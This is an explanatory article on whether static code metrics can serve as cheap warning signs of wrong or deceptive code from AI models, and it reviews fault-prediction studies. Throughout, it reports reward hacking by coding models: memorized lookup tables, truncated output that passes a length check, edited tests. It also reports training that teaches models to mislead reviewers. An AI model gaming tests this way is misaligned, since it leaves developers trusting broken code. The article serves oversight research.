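# Static code metrics as warning signs of wrong or deceptive code written by AI models

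## The problem: code that passes its tests and is still wrong

Static code metrics are numbers that a tool computes from a program's text without running it, such as how many lines and branches the program has and how deeply its loops and conditions are nested. Software engineers have used them since the 1970s to guess which parts of a system contain faults. They may also be useful for checking code written by language models, which can pass every test and still be wrong, sometimes by mistake and sometimes because the model found a way to pass without solving the task. *SpecBench* (Zhao, Srikanth and colleagues, 2026) points out that coding agents (models that write, run and revise code on their own) already produce more code than developers can review, so oversight comes to depend on the tests alone. A metric that takes little compute and tends to be high when something is wrong would help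 people decide which programs to review closely.

### How a model learns from tests

A language model first learns to write code by imitating existing programs. Then, in reinforcement learning, the model makes many attempts at a task, an automatic procedure scores them, and the training algorithm makes attempts like the high-scoring ones more likely. For code, the scoring procedure is usually a set of tests, each pairing an input with the output a correct program should give.

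*Rufus-Air* (Chang, Cheng et al., 2026) describes one such run at Amazon. The team collected 29,405 programming problems. In each round, the model received 128 of them and wrote 64 programs for each, or 8,192 programs per round. A script extracted the last block of Python from each answer and ran it against at most 50 tests in a sandbox, an isolated environment that limits the damage faulty or hostile code can do. A program earned a reward of 1 if it passed every test and 0 otherwise.

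The algorithm then compared each program with the other attempts at the same problem. If 16 of the 64 pass, the average reward is 0.25, and training makes programs that score above that average more likely and the rest less likely. If all 64 pass or all fail, the rewards are equal and the model can't learn from them, so before training the team removed problems that the model had solved in four out of four attempts. Training raised the share of problems that the model solved at the first attempt on LiveCodeBench, a collection of contest problems, from 68.6% to 75.9%.

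In symbols, for a program C and a set T of test inputs I with expected outputs O:

R(C, T) = 1 if C returns O on input I for every pair (I, O) in T, and 0 otherwise.

*Entropy-Regularized Rank-Masked Policy Optimization for Test-Time Reinforcement Learning in Code Generation* (2026) gives the reward in this form and describes it as reliable only if the test set is complete and the expected outputs are right. Real test sets are almost never complete, because fifty tests check only fifty inputs and most functions accept endlessly many. The reward also doesn't depend on how C arrives at its outputs.

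Developers therefore separate visible tests, which the model sees or is rewarded for passing, from hidden tests, which they withhold to judge whether the code works. Zhao and colleagues built 30 large tasks with both kinds of test. In a database task, for example, the visible tests try each type of query alone, and the hidden tests combine them as real users would. They measure the gap between the two pass rates. Code written honestly and competently should show no gap, because the written specification requires the combinations to work.

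### One small task, three wrong programs

Suppose the task is to return the second-largest distinct value in a list that always contains at least two different values. The visible tests are [3, 1, 2], which should give 2; [10, 40, 20, 30], which should give 30; and [5, 9], which should give 5. Each of these three invented programs passes all three tests.

```python
# plain sort
def second_largest(numbers):
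    return sorted(numbers)[-2]

# lookup table
def second_largest(numbers):
    known = {(3, 1, 2): 2, (10, 40, 20, 30): 30, (5, 9): 5}
    return known.get(tuple(numbers), 0)

# neighbour check
def second_largest(numbers):
    # remove repeated values, then rank what is left
    unique = [n for i, n in enumerate(numbers)
              if i == 0 or n != numbers[i - 1]]
    return sorted(unique)[-2]
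```

Two hidden tests contain a repeated value, and the right answer to both is 4.

| Program | Visible tests | [7, 7, 4] | [7, 4, 7] |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain sort | passes all 3 | 7, wrong | 7, wrong |
| Lookup table | passes all 3 | 0, wrong | 0, wrong |
| Neighbour check | passes all 3 | 4, right | 7, wrong |

Under the reward above, all three programs earn exactly what a correct solution earns.

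The plain sort is an honest mistake. Its author tried to solve the task but forgot about repeats, and wrapping the list in `set()` would fix the code. Frontier models make such mistakes on much harder work. *TestJack* (Yao, Wang et al., 2026) describes a patch that lets a program assign new values to selected positions of a list. The patch fails when the new values come from the same list, because it overwrites entries it still has to read, and the official tests didn't cover that case.

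The lookup table is a shortcut, meaning code that passes the tests without solving the task. Researchers usually call this reward hacking or specification gaming. Yao and colleagues found a case in which the task required one compressed file to be smaller than another. The model's code cut off the end of the compressed data, under the comment "Just force it to be strictly smaller if possible". The result was no longer a valid file, but the test compared only the lengths. Zhao and colleagues report a supposed compiler that was really a 2,900-line table of memorized test inputs. A model that has permission to edit the tests can also take a shortcut by changing them. *Benchmarking Reward Hack Detection in Code Environments via Contrastive Analysis* (Deshpande, Kannappan and Qian, 2026) lists 54 varieties of shortcut.

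*HackTrace* (Jiang, Li and colleagues, 2026) labels shortcut attempts separately from their outcomes, so a model that rewrites one test and still fails another counts as having attempted a shortcut. In 150 of the paper's cases, a program took a shortcut and still passed all 12 hidden tests. A detector can therefore be good at identifying either shortcuts or wrong code and poor at identifying the other.

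The neighbour check is an example of a flaw that misleads a reviewer. According to its comment, the code removes repeats, but it removes only those that sit side by side, which is the case a hurried reader is likely to try. Training can produce such code without anyone intending it. *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF* (Wen, Zhong and colleagues, 2024) studied reinforcement learning from human feedback, where the reward stands in for a person's approval. In a pilot study, reviewers tended to check a program with two or three simple tests. The team therefore rewarded a model for passing the two simplest tests of each problem, which favours programs that pass a quick check whether or not they are correct. The paper distinguishes this unintended misleading from the intended kind, such as when researchers train a model to write flawed code if a trigger appears in the prompt.

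A reader can't tell from the text of the neighbour check whether it is an honest mistake or deliberate deception, because a tired programmer could have written the same lines in good faith. A static metric is computed from the text alone, so it can't detect intent. At best, it can detect habits of style that go along with deception.

### How often it happens

Weak tests are an old problem, and they let through wrong code written by people too. *Coding Agents as Test-Suite Auditors* (2026) covers 20,375 submissions that the programming-contest site AtCoder had accepted, and records 589 verified cases of an accepted program failing on a legal input. Even a contest's official hidden tests, though a better measure than the visible ones, do not prove that a program is correct. Some test suites are much worse. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026), a cleaned-up benchmark of software repairs, dropped a task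 about adding a cache because the task's tests exercised only the error paths, so a cache that stored nothing and never found anything would have passed.

Reinforcement learning pushes models to exploit these gaps. *Towards Understanding Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2026) found that every frontier model it tested exploited flawed task specifications, and that training models to reason by reinforcement learning substantially raised the rate. *ImpossibleBench* (2025) gave models tasks whose tests contradicted the instructions, so a model could pass only by cheating. GPT-5 passed 54% of these tasks in one version of the experiment.

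Estimates for ordinary tasks vary widely. In *Security Tests as Executable Specifications for LLM Code Generation* (2026), between 5.6% and 18.8% of the programs that passed every visible test failed the hidden ones, depending on the setting. Yao and colleagues examined 4,487 passing runs by frontier agents and found that 1,545 (34.4%) broke a requirement of the task. For each of these, they produced a test that the reference solution passes and the agent's program fails. In *Auditing Reward Hackability in Code RL Training Environments*, Rajan (2026) examined 873 patches that had gone into a model's training data because they passed their tests. Of these, 19.4% behaved differently from the reference fix on a case that the task description covers, but after review Rajan counts only 6.9% as wrong fixes. One wrong fix skipped the path that the test checked, and another detected the test's random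 numbers and returned answers from a table.

The two audits can be compared on one benchmark, DeepSWE, where Yao and colleagues reject 43.5% of passing programs and Rajan rejects 0.9%. The samples differ, and Rajan presents the lower figure as a lower bound. Still, about 40% of the patches in Rajan's sample departed from the reference on a stated requirement, and later rounds of review, all by AI models, cut 542 candidates to 12. Most of the disagreement therefore seems to be about which differences count as faults, and much less about how the programs behave. The same uncertainty affects any score for a detector of wrong code, because somebody must first decide which programs are wrong.

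### What a cheap alarm has to do

A tripwire is an automatic check that takes little compute and flags code for closer review. A flag does not prove the code wrong. A developer can use a static metric as a tripwire by picking a threshold and flagging every program above it.

In a hypothetical set of 100 programs, all pass their visible tests, but hidden tests later show that 20 are faulty and 80 are sound. A tool has measured how deeply each program nests its loops and conditions.

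| Deepest nesting | Faulty programs | Sound programs |
|---|---|---|
| 1 level | 4 | 48 |
| 2 levels | 6 | 24 |
| 3 levels | 10 | 8 |
| Total | 20 | 80 |

Recall is the share of faulty programs that the check flags. With the threshold at three levels, it flags 10 of the 20 faulty programs, a recall of 50%. The false-alarm rate is the share of sound programs that it flags, here 8 of 80, or 10%. Lowering the threshold to two levels raises recall to 16 of 20, or 80%, and the false-alarm rate to 32 of 80, or 40%. Every threshold involves a trade-off like this, so a recall figure is of little use without its false-alarm rate, since a check that flags every program has perfect recall.

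AUC (area under the curve) rates the metric without fixing a threshold. It is the chance that a randomly chosen faulty program scores higher than a randomly chosen sound one, with ties counting half. The table contains 20 × 80 = 1,600 pairs of one faulty and one sound program. The faulty program is more deeply nested in 1,008 pairs and equally nested in 416, so the AUC is (1,008 + 208) / 1,600 = 0.76. Guessing gives 0.5 and a perfect ranking gives 1. A value well below 0.5 means that the metric ranks programs backwards, but it is still useful to anyone who knows to reverse the ranking.

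An AUC of 0.76 could still be worthless here, because the metric may only be separating hard tasks from easy ones. Hard tasks call for more deeply nested code and also produce more faults. Jiang and colleagues guard against this by computing the AUC separately for each programming problem and averaging the results. This within-problem comparison measures each faulty program only against correct solutions to the same task.

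### Why look at the text at all

Where good tests exist, running more of them is better than relying on static metrics, but someone has to write the tests and know the right answers. The audit by Yao and colleagues relies on a reference solution for every task. Their cost figures imply roughly $9 per program in model fees for the full procedure on three benchmarks. Rajan's probes cost far less, about five cents per patch, but they also compare each patch with a known fix. A developer who asks a model for something new has no reference solution or known fix to compare it with.

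Running unknown code also requires precautions. The *Hunyuan-A13B Technical Report* (2026) describes a cluster built for more than 1,000 simultaneous runs, cut off from files and networks to contain malicious programs. The textbook *Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2026) shows that the reward itself takes only a couple of dozen lines of Python, but warns that real use needs a hardened sandbox, resource limits and a security review. A static tool only parses the text, so the program never runs.

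Asking another model to read the code also avoids running it, but takes more time and computation. Jiang and colleagues found that classifiers built on static features took between 0.41 and 1.2 milliseconds per program on a single processor thread, while a prompted language model of modest size took about 36 milliseconds on a high-end graphics chip and read 1,140 extra tokens. Neither delay matters for one program, but the delays add up in a training run that produces thousands of programs a round. Model judges also miss problems. The best one that Deshpande and colleagues tried in January 2026 reached a detection score of 63%, though newer models may do better.

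A person can also check a warning from a simple metric more easily than one from a judge model. If the metric flags a function for nesting seven levels deep, the reviewer can open the file and look at the seventh level.

These advantages make static metrics attractive, but they don't show that the metrics work. We also need to know whether the metrics predict wrong code after controlling for task difficulty, whether a threshold or statistical model fitted on one body of code works on code from another project or AI system, and whether an AI model trained with the check in its reward stops writing bad code or learns to write bad code that scores well. The answers may well differ between a general measure such as nesting depth and a feature built to catch one known trick, such as a count of expected test outputs that appear as constants in the program. The second kind of check would flag the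 lookup table above, and neither kind would flag the plain sort.

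## How the metrics are computed and what they cannot register

Tools that compute static metrics differ in what they count, so the calculations here follow *Introduction to Code Metrics*, the manual for Radon, a free tool for Python. *Enhancing LLM-Based Code Generation with Complexity Metrics* (Sepidband, Taherkhani and colleagues, 2025) and *Beyond Functional Correctness* (Huang, Mahmud and colleagues, 2026) both used Radon to measure code written by language models.

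The example is a function that takes a list of exam scores and returns how many are at least as high as a cutoff.

```python
def count_passing(scores, cutoff):
    count = 0
    for score in scores:
        if score >= cutoff:
            count += 1
    return count
```

### Lines, branches and nesting

The simplest metric is lines of code. Source lines of code exclude blank lines and comments, while logical lines count statements regardless of layout. The example has six source lines and six logical lines.

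Thomas McCabe proposed cyclomatic complexity in 1976 as a way to find parts of a program that would be hard to test. It starts from the control-flow graph, in which each node is a statement (or a run of statements that always execute together) and each edge is a possible step from one node to the next. With E edges, N nodes and P separate functions, the complexity is

v = E − N + 2P

The example has five nodes: setting the count to zero, checking whether any scores remain, comparing a score with the cutoff, adding one, and returning the count. Six edges connect them, so v = 6 − 5 + 2 = 3. This is the number of linearly independent paths, which are basic routes that combine to give every possible route through the function. The function takes one such route for an empty list, another for a list with one score below the cutoff, and a third for a list with one score above it.

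For a single function, the formula reduces to the number of decisions plus one, which is how Radon computes it. Radon adds one for each `if`, `elif`, `for`, `while`, `except`, `with`, `assert`, comprehension (a loop written inside an expression) and Boolean operator (`and` or `or`). An `else` adds nothing, because the decision is at the `if`. *Empirical analysis of the relationship between CC and SLOC* (Landman, Serebrenik and colleagues, 2015) notes that other tools use different rules, so tools give different values for the same program. McCabe suggested splitting any function that scores above 10, with exceptions for long lists of simple cases.

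Cyclomatic complexity leaves out a lot that makes code hard to follow. *A critique of cyclomatic complexity as a software metric* (Shepperd, 1988) points out that a sequence of statements without branches scores 1 however long it is, and that a decision counts the same whether it stands alone or is nested inside five others. Two other metrics account for nesting. Maximum nesting depth is the largest number of loops and conditions that enclose one another, which is 2 in the example. Cognitive complexity, introduced by the company SonarSource, adds one for each loop or condition and one more for every level of nesting around it, along with some smaller rules. The example scores 3, with 1 for the loop and 2 for the condition inside it. Despite its name, cognitive complexity is computed from the code alone and doesn't measure anyone's mental effort.

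### Halstead's formulas and the maintainability index

Maurice Halstead's metrics, from the 1970s, treat a program as a string of operators (symbols that do something, such as `+`) and operands (the values they act on). A tool counts the distinct operators n1, the distinct operands n2, and the total occurrences of each, N1 and N2. From these it computes:

- length N = N1 + N2
- vocabulary n = n1 + n2
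- volume V = N log2(n)
- difficulty D = (n1/2) × (N2/n2)
- effort E = D × V

Picking one symbol from a vocabulary of n takes log2(n) bits, so volume is roughly the number of bits needed to write the program. Difficulty rises when a program uses more kinds of operators or reuses the same operands.

Radon counts only arithmetic, comparison and logical operators and the values they act on, and ignores plain assignments, keywords and function calls. The example therefore has two operators, `>=` and `+=`, and four operands, `score`, `cutoff`, `count` and `1`, each occurring once. Length and vocabulary are both 6, volume is 6 × log2(6) = 15.5, difficulty is 1 × 1 = 1, and effort is 15.5. Halstead also estimated the time needed to write a program as E/18 seconds and the number of bugs in the finished program as V/3000, which gives 0.9 seconds and 0.005 bugs for the example.

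The maintainability index puts several metrics into one score, meant to show how easily a programmer could understand and change the code. Radon's version is

MI = max(0, 100 × (171 − 5.2 ln V − 0.23 G − 16.2 ln L + 50 sin √(2.4 C)) / 171)

where V is Halstead volume, G is total cyclomatic complexity, L is source lines and C is the percentage of comment lines, converted to radians. Higher is better, and the example scores 74.3. Radon's own manual calls the index very experimental and advises taking it less seriously than the other metrics.

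### One changed character

If `>=` is replaced with `>`, the function counts only scores above the cutoff. With a cutoff of 60, a student who scores exactly 60 no longer passes.

| Metric | With `>=` (right) | With `>` (wrong) |
|---|---|---|
| Source lines | 6 | 6 |
| Cyclomatic complexity | 3 | 3 |
| Maximum nesting depth | 2 | 2 |
| Cognitive complexity | 3 | 3 |
| Halstead volume | 15.5 | 15.5 |
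| Halstead difficulty | 1 | 1 |
| Halstead effort | 15.5 | 15.5 |
| Halstead's predicted bugs | 0.005 | 0.005 |
| Maintainability index | 74.3 | 74.3 |
| Result for scores 50, 60, 70 and cutoff 60 | 2 | 1 |

Adding more counts doesn't help distinguish the two versions. Sepidband and colleagues used 53 metrics, including the numbers of loops, comparisons, variables and literal values, and the frequency of each of Python's 35 keywords. All 53 are the same for both versions.

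Better counting wouldn't let static code metrics detect whether a program is correct, because they take only the program as input. Correctness also depends on the specification, meaning what somebody wanted the program to do. Suppose a teacher has a program that uses `>` to count the scores above a cutoff. It is correct if the teacher wanted only those scores, but wrong if the teacher also wanted scores equal to the cutoff. The code, and therefore its metrics, would be the same in both cases. A test contains a small piece of the specification, so a single test with a score equal to the cutoff would expose the error.

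A metric can still correlate with errors if programmers or models tend to write differently when they get a task wrong. Sepidband and colleagues give an example in which GPT-4o had to return the even digits between two positive integers. Its first answer returned all even numbers in the range, including those above 8, and had a Halstead effort of 94.89. A correct answer, which checked whether each number was in the set {2, 4, 6, 8}, had an effort of 48.60. The wrong program looks more complex here, but adding `and i < 10` to its condition corrects it and raises its effort, counted the same way, to 259. A correct program can therefore score higher or lower than a wrong one, depending on how its author wrote it.

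The earlier programs for finding the second-largest value are another example. The lookup table of memorized answers has a cyclomatic complexity of 1 because it contains no decisions. The plain sort that forgets about repeats also scores 1, and so does a correct solution that removes repeats with `set()` before sorting. Shepperd describes a related objection to McCabe's metric, that replacing a chain of conditions with a table greatly lowers the complexity but leaves just as many boundary cases to test.

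### Rewriting code without changing what it does

The opposite also happens, and a metric can change when behaviour doesn't. Here is the scoring function again, correct and split in two.

```python
def add_if_passing(count, score, cutoff):
    if score >= cutoff:
        return count + 1
    return count

def count_passing(scores, cutoff):
    count = 0
    for score in scores:
        count = add_if_passing(count, score, cutoff)
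    return count
```

It returns the same result as the original for every list and cutoff. But each function now has a cyclomatic complexity of 2, down from 3 in the original, and the maximum nesting depth has dropped from 2 to 1. The total complexity has risen from 3 to 4 because each function contributes its own "plus one". Shepperd calls this effect bizarre, since programmers split functions to make programs simpler. A tool would record an improvement if it reported the worst function, but a decline if it reported the total. The wrong version can be split in the same way and still returns wrong results.

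Metrics also depend on how code is laid out and phrased. *A New Suite of Metrics for Object-Oriented Software* (Stein, Etzkorn and colleagues, 2004) gives a six-line C++ fragment that sets a variable to true if an account balance is smaller than a withdrawal and to false otherwise. The single line `bounce = balance < withdrawal;` does the same job without a branch. The Shape of Code blog post *McCabe’s cyclomatic complexity and accounting fraud* (2018) compares rearranging code to improve its numbers to falsifying accounts. Such rewriting takes no special skill, but what a model does when its reward depends on a metric is a separate question.

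The maintainability index is especially easy to raise, because comments increase it. Adding one comment line to the six-line function raises its index from 74 to about 95. A false comment, such as the one describing the neighbour check as removing all repeated values, raises it as much as a true one.

Comments have a large effect on the index when it is used to measure model-written code. On the hard problems in Huang and colleagues' data, programs by Google's Gemini 2.5 Pro averaged 46 source lines, 17 comment lines and an index of 70. Programs by DeepSeek's R1 averaged 48 source lines, almost no comments and an index of 43. Under the index's formula, the differences in length and cyclomatic complexity explain only about one point of that 27-point gap, so comments probably explain most of it. An alarm based on the index would mostly flag the model that writes fewer comments.

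### Coupling and cohesion

Larger programs often group data and the functions that work on it into units called classes. The functions in a class are its methods, and its stored data are its attributes. Much of the research on metrics and faults measures whole classes, using a set of metrics that Shyam Chidamber and Chris Kemerer proposed in the 1990s. *The Confounding Effect of Class Size on the Validity of Object-oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and Goel, 1999) defines them as follows.

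| Metric | What it counts |
|---|---|
| Weighted methods per class (WMC) | the methods in a class, here each weighted by its cyclomatic complexity |
| Coupling between objects (CBO) | the other classes whose methods or attributes this class uses, or that use its own |
| Response for a class (RFC) | the methods in the class plus the methods they call directly |
| Lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) | pairs of methods that share no attribute, minus pairs that do, with a minimum of 0 |
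| Depth of inheritance tree (DIT) | the steps from the class up to the root of its family of classes |
| Number of children (NOC) | the classes that inherit from this class |

Coupling describes how much a class depends on other classes, and cohesion describes how well its own parts belong together. Suppose a class has three methods, two of which use only the attribute `balance` and the third only `log`. Two pairs of methods share no attribute and one pair does, so the class's lack of cohesion in methods (LCOM) is 2 − 1 = 1. The theory behind these metrics is that a class with many connections and little cohesion is harder to keep in mind, and that programmers make more mistakes in code they struggle to understand.

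It is less certain that each metric measures the property it is named after. *Assessing the Construct Validity of Object-Oriented, Class-Level Code Quality Metrics* (2026), a statistical study of Java projects, found that its three cohesion metrics were all variants of LCOM. Such similar formulas will agree with each other whether or not they measure cohesion, so their agreement is poor evidence that they do.

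### How much of this is just length?

Almost all of these metrics rise as code gets longer, because more lines leave room for more branches, symbols, methods and calls. Longer code also has room for more mistakes, so a complexity metric may predict faults only because it tracks length. Length is a confounder, a variable related to both the metric and the faults that makes the link between them look stronger than it is.

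El Emam and colleagues illustrate this with invented data on 220 classes. They use the odds ratio, which is the odds that a highly coupled class is faulty divided by the odds for a class with low coupling. A ratio of 1 means coupling makes no difference.

| Classes | High coupling: faulty / sound | Low coupling: faulty / sound | Odds ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| All | 91 / 19 | 19 / 91 | 22.9 |
| Large only | 90 / 9 | 10 / 1 | 1 |
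| Small only | 1 / 10 | 9 / 90 | 1 |

Across all the classes, highly coupled ones are faulty far more often, but only because most of them are large. At any level of coupling, ten in eleven large classes are faulty, compared with one in eleven small classes.

The team then looked for this pattern in real software: 174 C++ classes from a telecommunications framework, 70 of which had contained faults that users ran into. For each metric they fitted a model of the form

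probability of a fault = 1 / (1 + e^−(b0 + b1 × metric + b2 × lines))

once without the term for lines and once with it. The table shows how much the odds of a fault multiply when the metric rises by one standard deviation, a typical amount of variation between classes. The correlations are Spearman correlations, which compare rankings and run from −1 to 1.

| Metric | Correlation with lines of code | Odds multiplier, ignoring size | Odds multiplier, controlling for size |
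|---|---|---|---|
| WMC | 0.88 | 1.74 | 0.80 |
| RFC | 0.88 | 1.84 | 0.73 |
| Methods added by a subclass | 0.86 | 1.98 | 0.97 |
| CBO | 0.46 | 1.39 | 1.02 |
| LCOM | 0.24 | 1.33 | 1.11 |

Without controlling for size, the study reproduces the positive results that earlier researchers reported. With size in the model, none of the five metrics has a statistically significant link to faults, while the number of lines has one in every case. Depth of inheritance, which had almost no correlation with size, didn't predict faults even without the control. The sample is small for separating the effects of two quantities that correlate at 0.88, so the result doesn't prove that the metrics add nothing, though the team checked whether this correlation made its estimates unstable and found no serious problem.

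Shepperd had reviewed the published tests of cyclomatic complexity a decade earlier and reached a similar view. The metric's ability to predict errors and development time varied widely between studies, and in over a third of them a plain count of lines did better. Shepperd concluded that for many programs the metric is no more than a stand-in for length. Shape of Code's *Halstead/McCabe* (2025) argues that Halstead's and McCabe's metrics are both just complicated ways of counting lines.

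Researchers now usually check for this with a partial correlation, which *Rethinking Complexity Metrics for LLM-Integrated Applications* (2026) describes as the gold standard for validating a metric. If x is the metric, y the number of faults and z the length (often its logarithm, because a few files are enormous), the correlation between x and y with length held constant is

r(xy|z) = (r(xy) − r(xz) r(yz)) / √((1 − r(xz)²)(1 − r(yz)²))

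Suppose a metric correlates at 0.4 with faults and at 0.8 with length, and length correlates at 0.5 with faults. The numerator of the partial correlation between the metric and faults, controlling for length, is 0.4 − 0.8 × 0.5 = 0, so the metric adds nothing to length as a predictor of faults.

Yossi Gil and Gal Lalouche reported the broadest negative result in a 2017 study that compared metrics with how often programmers later changed the code. Their projects had between 16 and 197 developers and one to 13 years of history. *An Empirical Study on Maintainable Method Size in Java* (2022) summarizes their finding that other metrics are effective only to the extent that they correlate with size. In a summary of related doctoral work, Lalouche (2017) describes reducing a large set of metrics to a few independent components. Only the component representing size stayed consistent across projects,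 or even across versions of the same project.

### Do any metrics add something beyond length?

Landman and colleagues challenge the claim that cyclomatic complexity and length are nearly the same thing. They collected 33 papers that report how closely the two are related, usually as R², the share of the variation in one that a straight-line fit to the other explains. Most values were above 0.5 and several were around 0.9. But many of these studies added up the complexity of all the functions in a file or program before comparing it with length. This raises the correlation, because a file with more functions has both more lines and more decisions. A 1984 study found no correlation across individual modules, then grouped them by size and reported an R² of 0.94 for the five group averages.

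Landman's team measured 17.6 million Java methods and 6.3 million C functions individually. They found only a moderate linear correlation between length and cyclomatic complexity, because the variation in complexity among functions of the same length grew with length. A long function may contain many conditions or only a list of assignments, and line count doesn't distinguish the two. Cyclomatic complexity therefore contains information that length doesn't, but this doesn't show that the extra information is related to faults.

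Chowdhury, Holmes and colleagues (2022), in *Revisiting the debate*, tested whether other metrics are still useful once size is known. They followed about 730,000 Java methods through the full history of 47 open-source projects and compared seven metrics with how much programmers later revised each method. Adding a metric to a model that already contained size improved the prediction, but its usefulness varied with the circumstances. Nesting depth, for instance, worked better for short methods than for long ones, because long methods differ too little in depth. The study is large and covers each project separately, but it predicts revisions, which programmers make for many reasons besides fixing faults.

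Evidence on faults themselves is thinner. *A Validation of Object-Oriented Metrics* (El Emam, Benlarbi and colleagues, 1999) tested 24 metrics on another telecommunications system, in which 31 of 85 classes had been faulty. Four metrics were still linked to faults after the team controlled for size. Two of these, both measures of coupling, were useful for prediction, and one of the two was CBO, which had lost its link in the 174-class study. At the significance level the team used, 24 useless metrics would produce about one false positive on average, so four is more than chance would suggest, but not by a wide margin. Coupling is at least a plausible candidate because it describes connections to other code, which the length of a class doesn't show directly.

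Other critics object to controlling for size at all. Evanco (2003), in *Comments on "The confounding effect of class size"*, replies to El Emam's first study that a confounder has to come before the thing it confounds, and that size doesn't come before many of the design choices the metrics measure. For example, the code that connects a class to five others makes the class longer. *How Scale Affects Structure in Java Programs* (2015) likewise argues that it makes little sense to ask what happens when coupling rises and length stays fixed, because more coupling usually takes more lines. On this view, controlling for length removes part of the real effect of coupling.

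The objection is strong if the question is whether coupling causes faults, such as when a company is writing design rules. It matters much less when a metric is used as a warning sign, only to pick out the code most worth reviewing. If counting lines picks out the same code as a complicated metric, the complicated metric is unnecessary, regardless of whether code size affects what it measures or the reverse.

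Dividing a metric by length does not remove its relationship with length. Cyclomatic complexity is never below 1, so a two-line function scores at least 0.5 per line, and a 40-line function would need a complexity of 20 to match that. Chowdhury and colleagues found that complexity per line tends to be higher in short methods, and that other metrics also remain related to length after division, some in the opposite direction. Huang and colleagues' figures for programs by OpenAI's o3 model fit this pattern. From easy problems to hard ones, average complexity rises from 6.3 to 15.9 and average length from 12 to 37 source lines, but complexity per 100 lines falls from 51 to 43.

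Huang and colleagues warn that a wrong program written by a model may be short and simple because the model left out a branch or stopped before finishing. Errors can therefore accompany either long or short code. Hard tasks produce long programs and many errors, but within one task the program with a missing part may be the shortest.

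## How well metrics predict faults in human-written software

Researchers test whether metrics predict faults by building defect predictors, statistical models that use metrics to estimate which parts of a program are faulty. Most experiments train and test the predictor on the same project, so the programmers, the style and the purpose of the code stay roughly constant. These conditions favour static metrics, and most of the studies Hall and colleagues reviewed found worse results when a predictor was applied to another project.

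### Building a defect predictor

Researchers divide one release of a program into modules, which may be functions, classes or files. They label each module using the project's bug tracker, which lists reported faults, and its version-control system, which stores every change to the code. If the note on a change mentions a bug report, the researchers assume the change fixed that bug and label the modules it altered as faulty. They label all other modules as clean, though some contain faults that nobody has found yet.

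The researchers then compute metrics for each module and fit a classifier, a procedure that turns the metrics into an estimated chance of a fault. The logistic model that El Emam and colleagues used on telecommunications code is one example. Another is Naive Bayes, which records how common each metric value is among faulty and clean modules. For metrics x1 to xk, it computes

P(faulty) × P(x1 | faulty) × … × P(xk | faulty)

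and the same product for clean modules, then divides the first by the sum of the two.

Suppose a project has 1,000 modules, 100 of them faulty. Of the faulty modules, 60% are long and 50% are deeply nested, compared with 20% and 25% of the clean ones. For a module that is both long and deeply nested, multiplying the rates gives 0.1 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.030 for faulty and 0.9 × 0.2 × 0.25 = 0.045 for clean, so the estimated chance of a fault is 0.030 / (0.030 + 0.045) = 40%.

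| Module | Estimated chance of a fault |
|---|---|
| Long and deeply nested | 40% |
| Long only | 18% |
| Deeply nested only | 10% |
| Neither | 4% |

A threshold of 15% flags every long module, which gives a recall of 60% and a false-alarm rate of 20%. In this example, nesting changes the estimates but not which modules get flagged.

The method is called naive because it treats the metrics as independent within each group, which is almost always false for code. A long module is likely to be deeply nested too, so the classifier partly counts its length twice and gives an estimate that is too extreme. It may still rank the modules usefully, which is enough for an alarm because an alarm depends only on their order.

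The last step is to test the predictor on modules it wasn't trained on. In ten-fold cross-validation, researchers split the modules at random into ten groups, train on nine and test on the tenth. They repeat this until every group has served once as the test, then average the ten results. In *A Systematic Literature Review on Fault Prediction Performance in Software Engineering*, Hall, Beecham and colleagues (2012) assessed 208 studies published between 2000 and 2010 and rejected 41 that hadn't tested predictions on unseen modules. Some only reported correlations between metrics and faults, and others tested the model on its own training data.

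### The best-known results

Tim Menzies, Jeremy Greenwald and Art Frank published the most influential experiment in 2007. They used data that NASA had released on its contractors' software, with metrics and a fault record for each module. They trained Naive Bayes on the logarithms of the metrics and reported an average recall of 71% with a false-alarm rate of 25%. They also argued that how the classifier used the metrics mattered more than the old dispute over whether to use McCabe's, Halstead's or a count of lines. According to *Retrospective* (2025), which looks back at the 2007 paper, that paper was the most cited per month in software engineering at its peak in 2016. By 2018, a fifth of the leading papers in its journal used material that it had introduced or spread.

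An alarm with those two rates has an AUC of 0.73, which is clearly better than guessing. The share of its flags that are correct depends on the base rate. If 100 of 1,000 modules are faulty, the alarm flags 71 faulty modules and 225 clean ones, so 24% of its flags are correct. If only 10 are faulty, it flags about 7 faulty modules and 248 clean ones, so 3% are correct.

Other researchers tried to improve on this with better classifiers. In 2008 Stefan Lessmann and colleagues compared 22 of them on the NASA data and found no statistically significant difference in performance among 17 of them. *Defect prediction from static code features* (2010) acknowledges that better data-mining technology wasn't producing better defect predictors. It argues that researchers had reached the limit of what they could gain by training classifiers to maximize AUC. Another possible limit is the metrics themselves,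 since no classifier can tell a faulty module from a clean one if both have the same metrics.

The review by Hall and colleagues is a useful check because it draws on different software. Only 36 of the 208 studies gave enough detail to pass its quality criteria. Of the 114 that failed for describing their software too poorly, 58 failed because they used the NASA data, which came from systems whose maturity nobody had documented. Three studies with NASA data passed, but only because they also covered other software, and the reviewers left out their NASA models.

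The reviewers compared 206 models from 19 of the remaining studies. Models that used only lines of code did about as well as those that used only object-oriented metrics, such as coupling, and better than those that used only other static metrics, mostly measures of complexity. Adding complexity metrics to the object-oriented ones didn't seem to help. The most accurate models combined several kinds of information, such as code metrics, records of past changes and the words in the source code. Simple classifiers, including Naive Bayes, generally did better than more complicated ones.

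These comparisons are rough because the reviewers compared results from different studies without testing whether the differences were statistically significant, and 108 of the 206 models came from a single program, the Eclipse programming environment. Some individual studies found that other metrics predicted faults better than line counts. But the result comes from a separate set of experiments and agrees with the evidence that complexity metrics contain little information about faults beyond length.

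These accuracy figures mostly don't reflect how serious the faults are, because only one of the 36 studies in the review took severity into account. The others would count a misspelled error message the same as a fault that destroys a customer's data, partly because developers' severity ratings are too inconsistent to use.

### Errors in the NASA data

For years, many researchers used the NASA data without checking it closely. Shepperd, Song and colleagues (2012), in *Data Quality*, examined the two versions in circulation and found that no data set was exactly the same in both. They also counted several kinds of problem, which the table shows for five data sets in the version from NASA's own site.

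| Data set | Modules | Identical records | Same metrics, opposite labels | Impossible values |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| JM1 | 10,878 | 2,628 | 889 | 0 |
| KC1 | 2,107 | 1,070 | 253 | 0 |
| MC1 | 9,466 | 7,972 | 106 | 4,841 |
| PC4 | 1,458 | 166 | 3 | 111 |
| PC5 | 17,186 | 15,730 | 1,725 | 1,772 |

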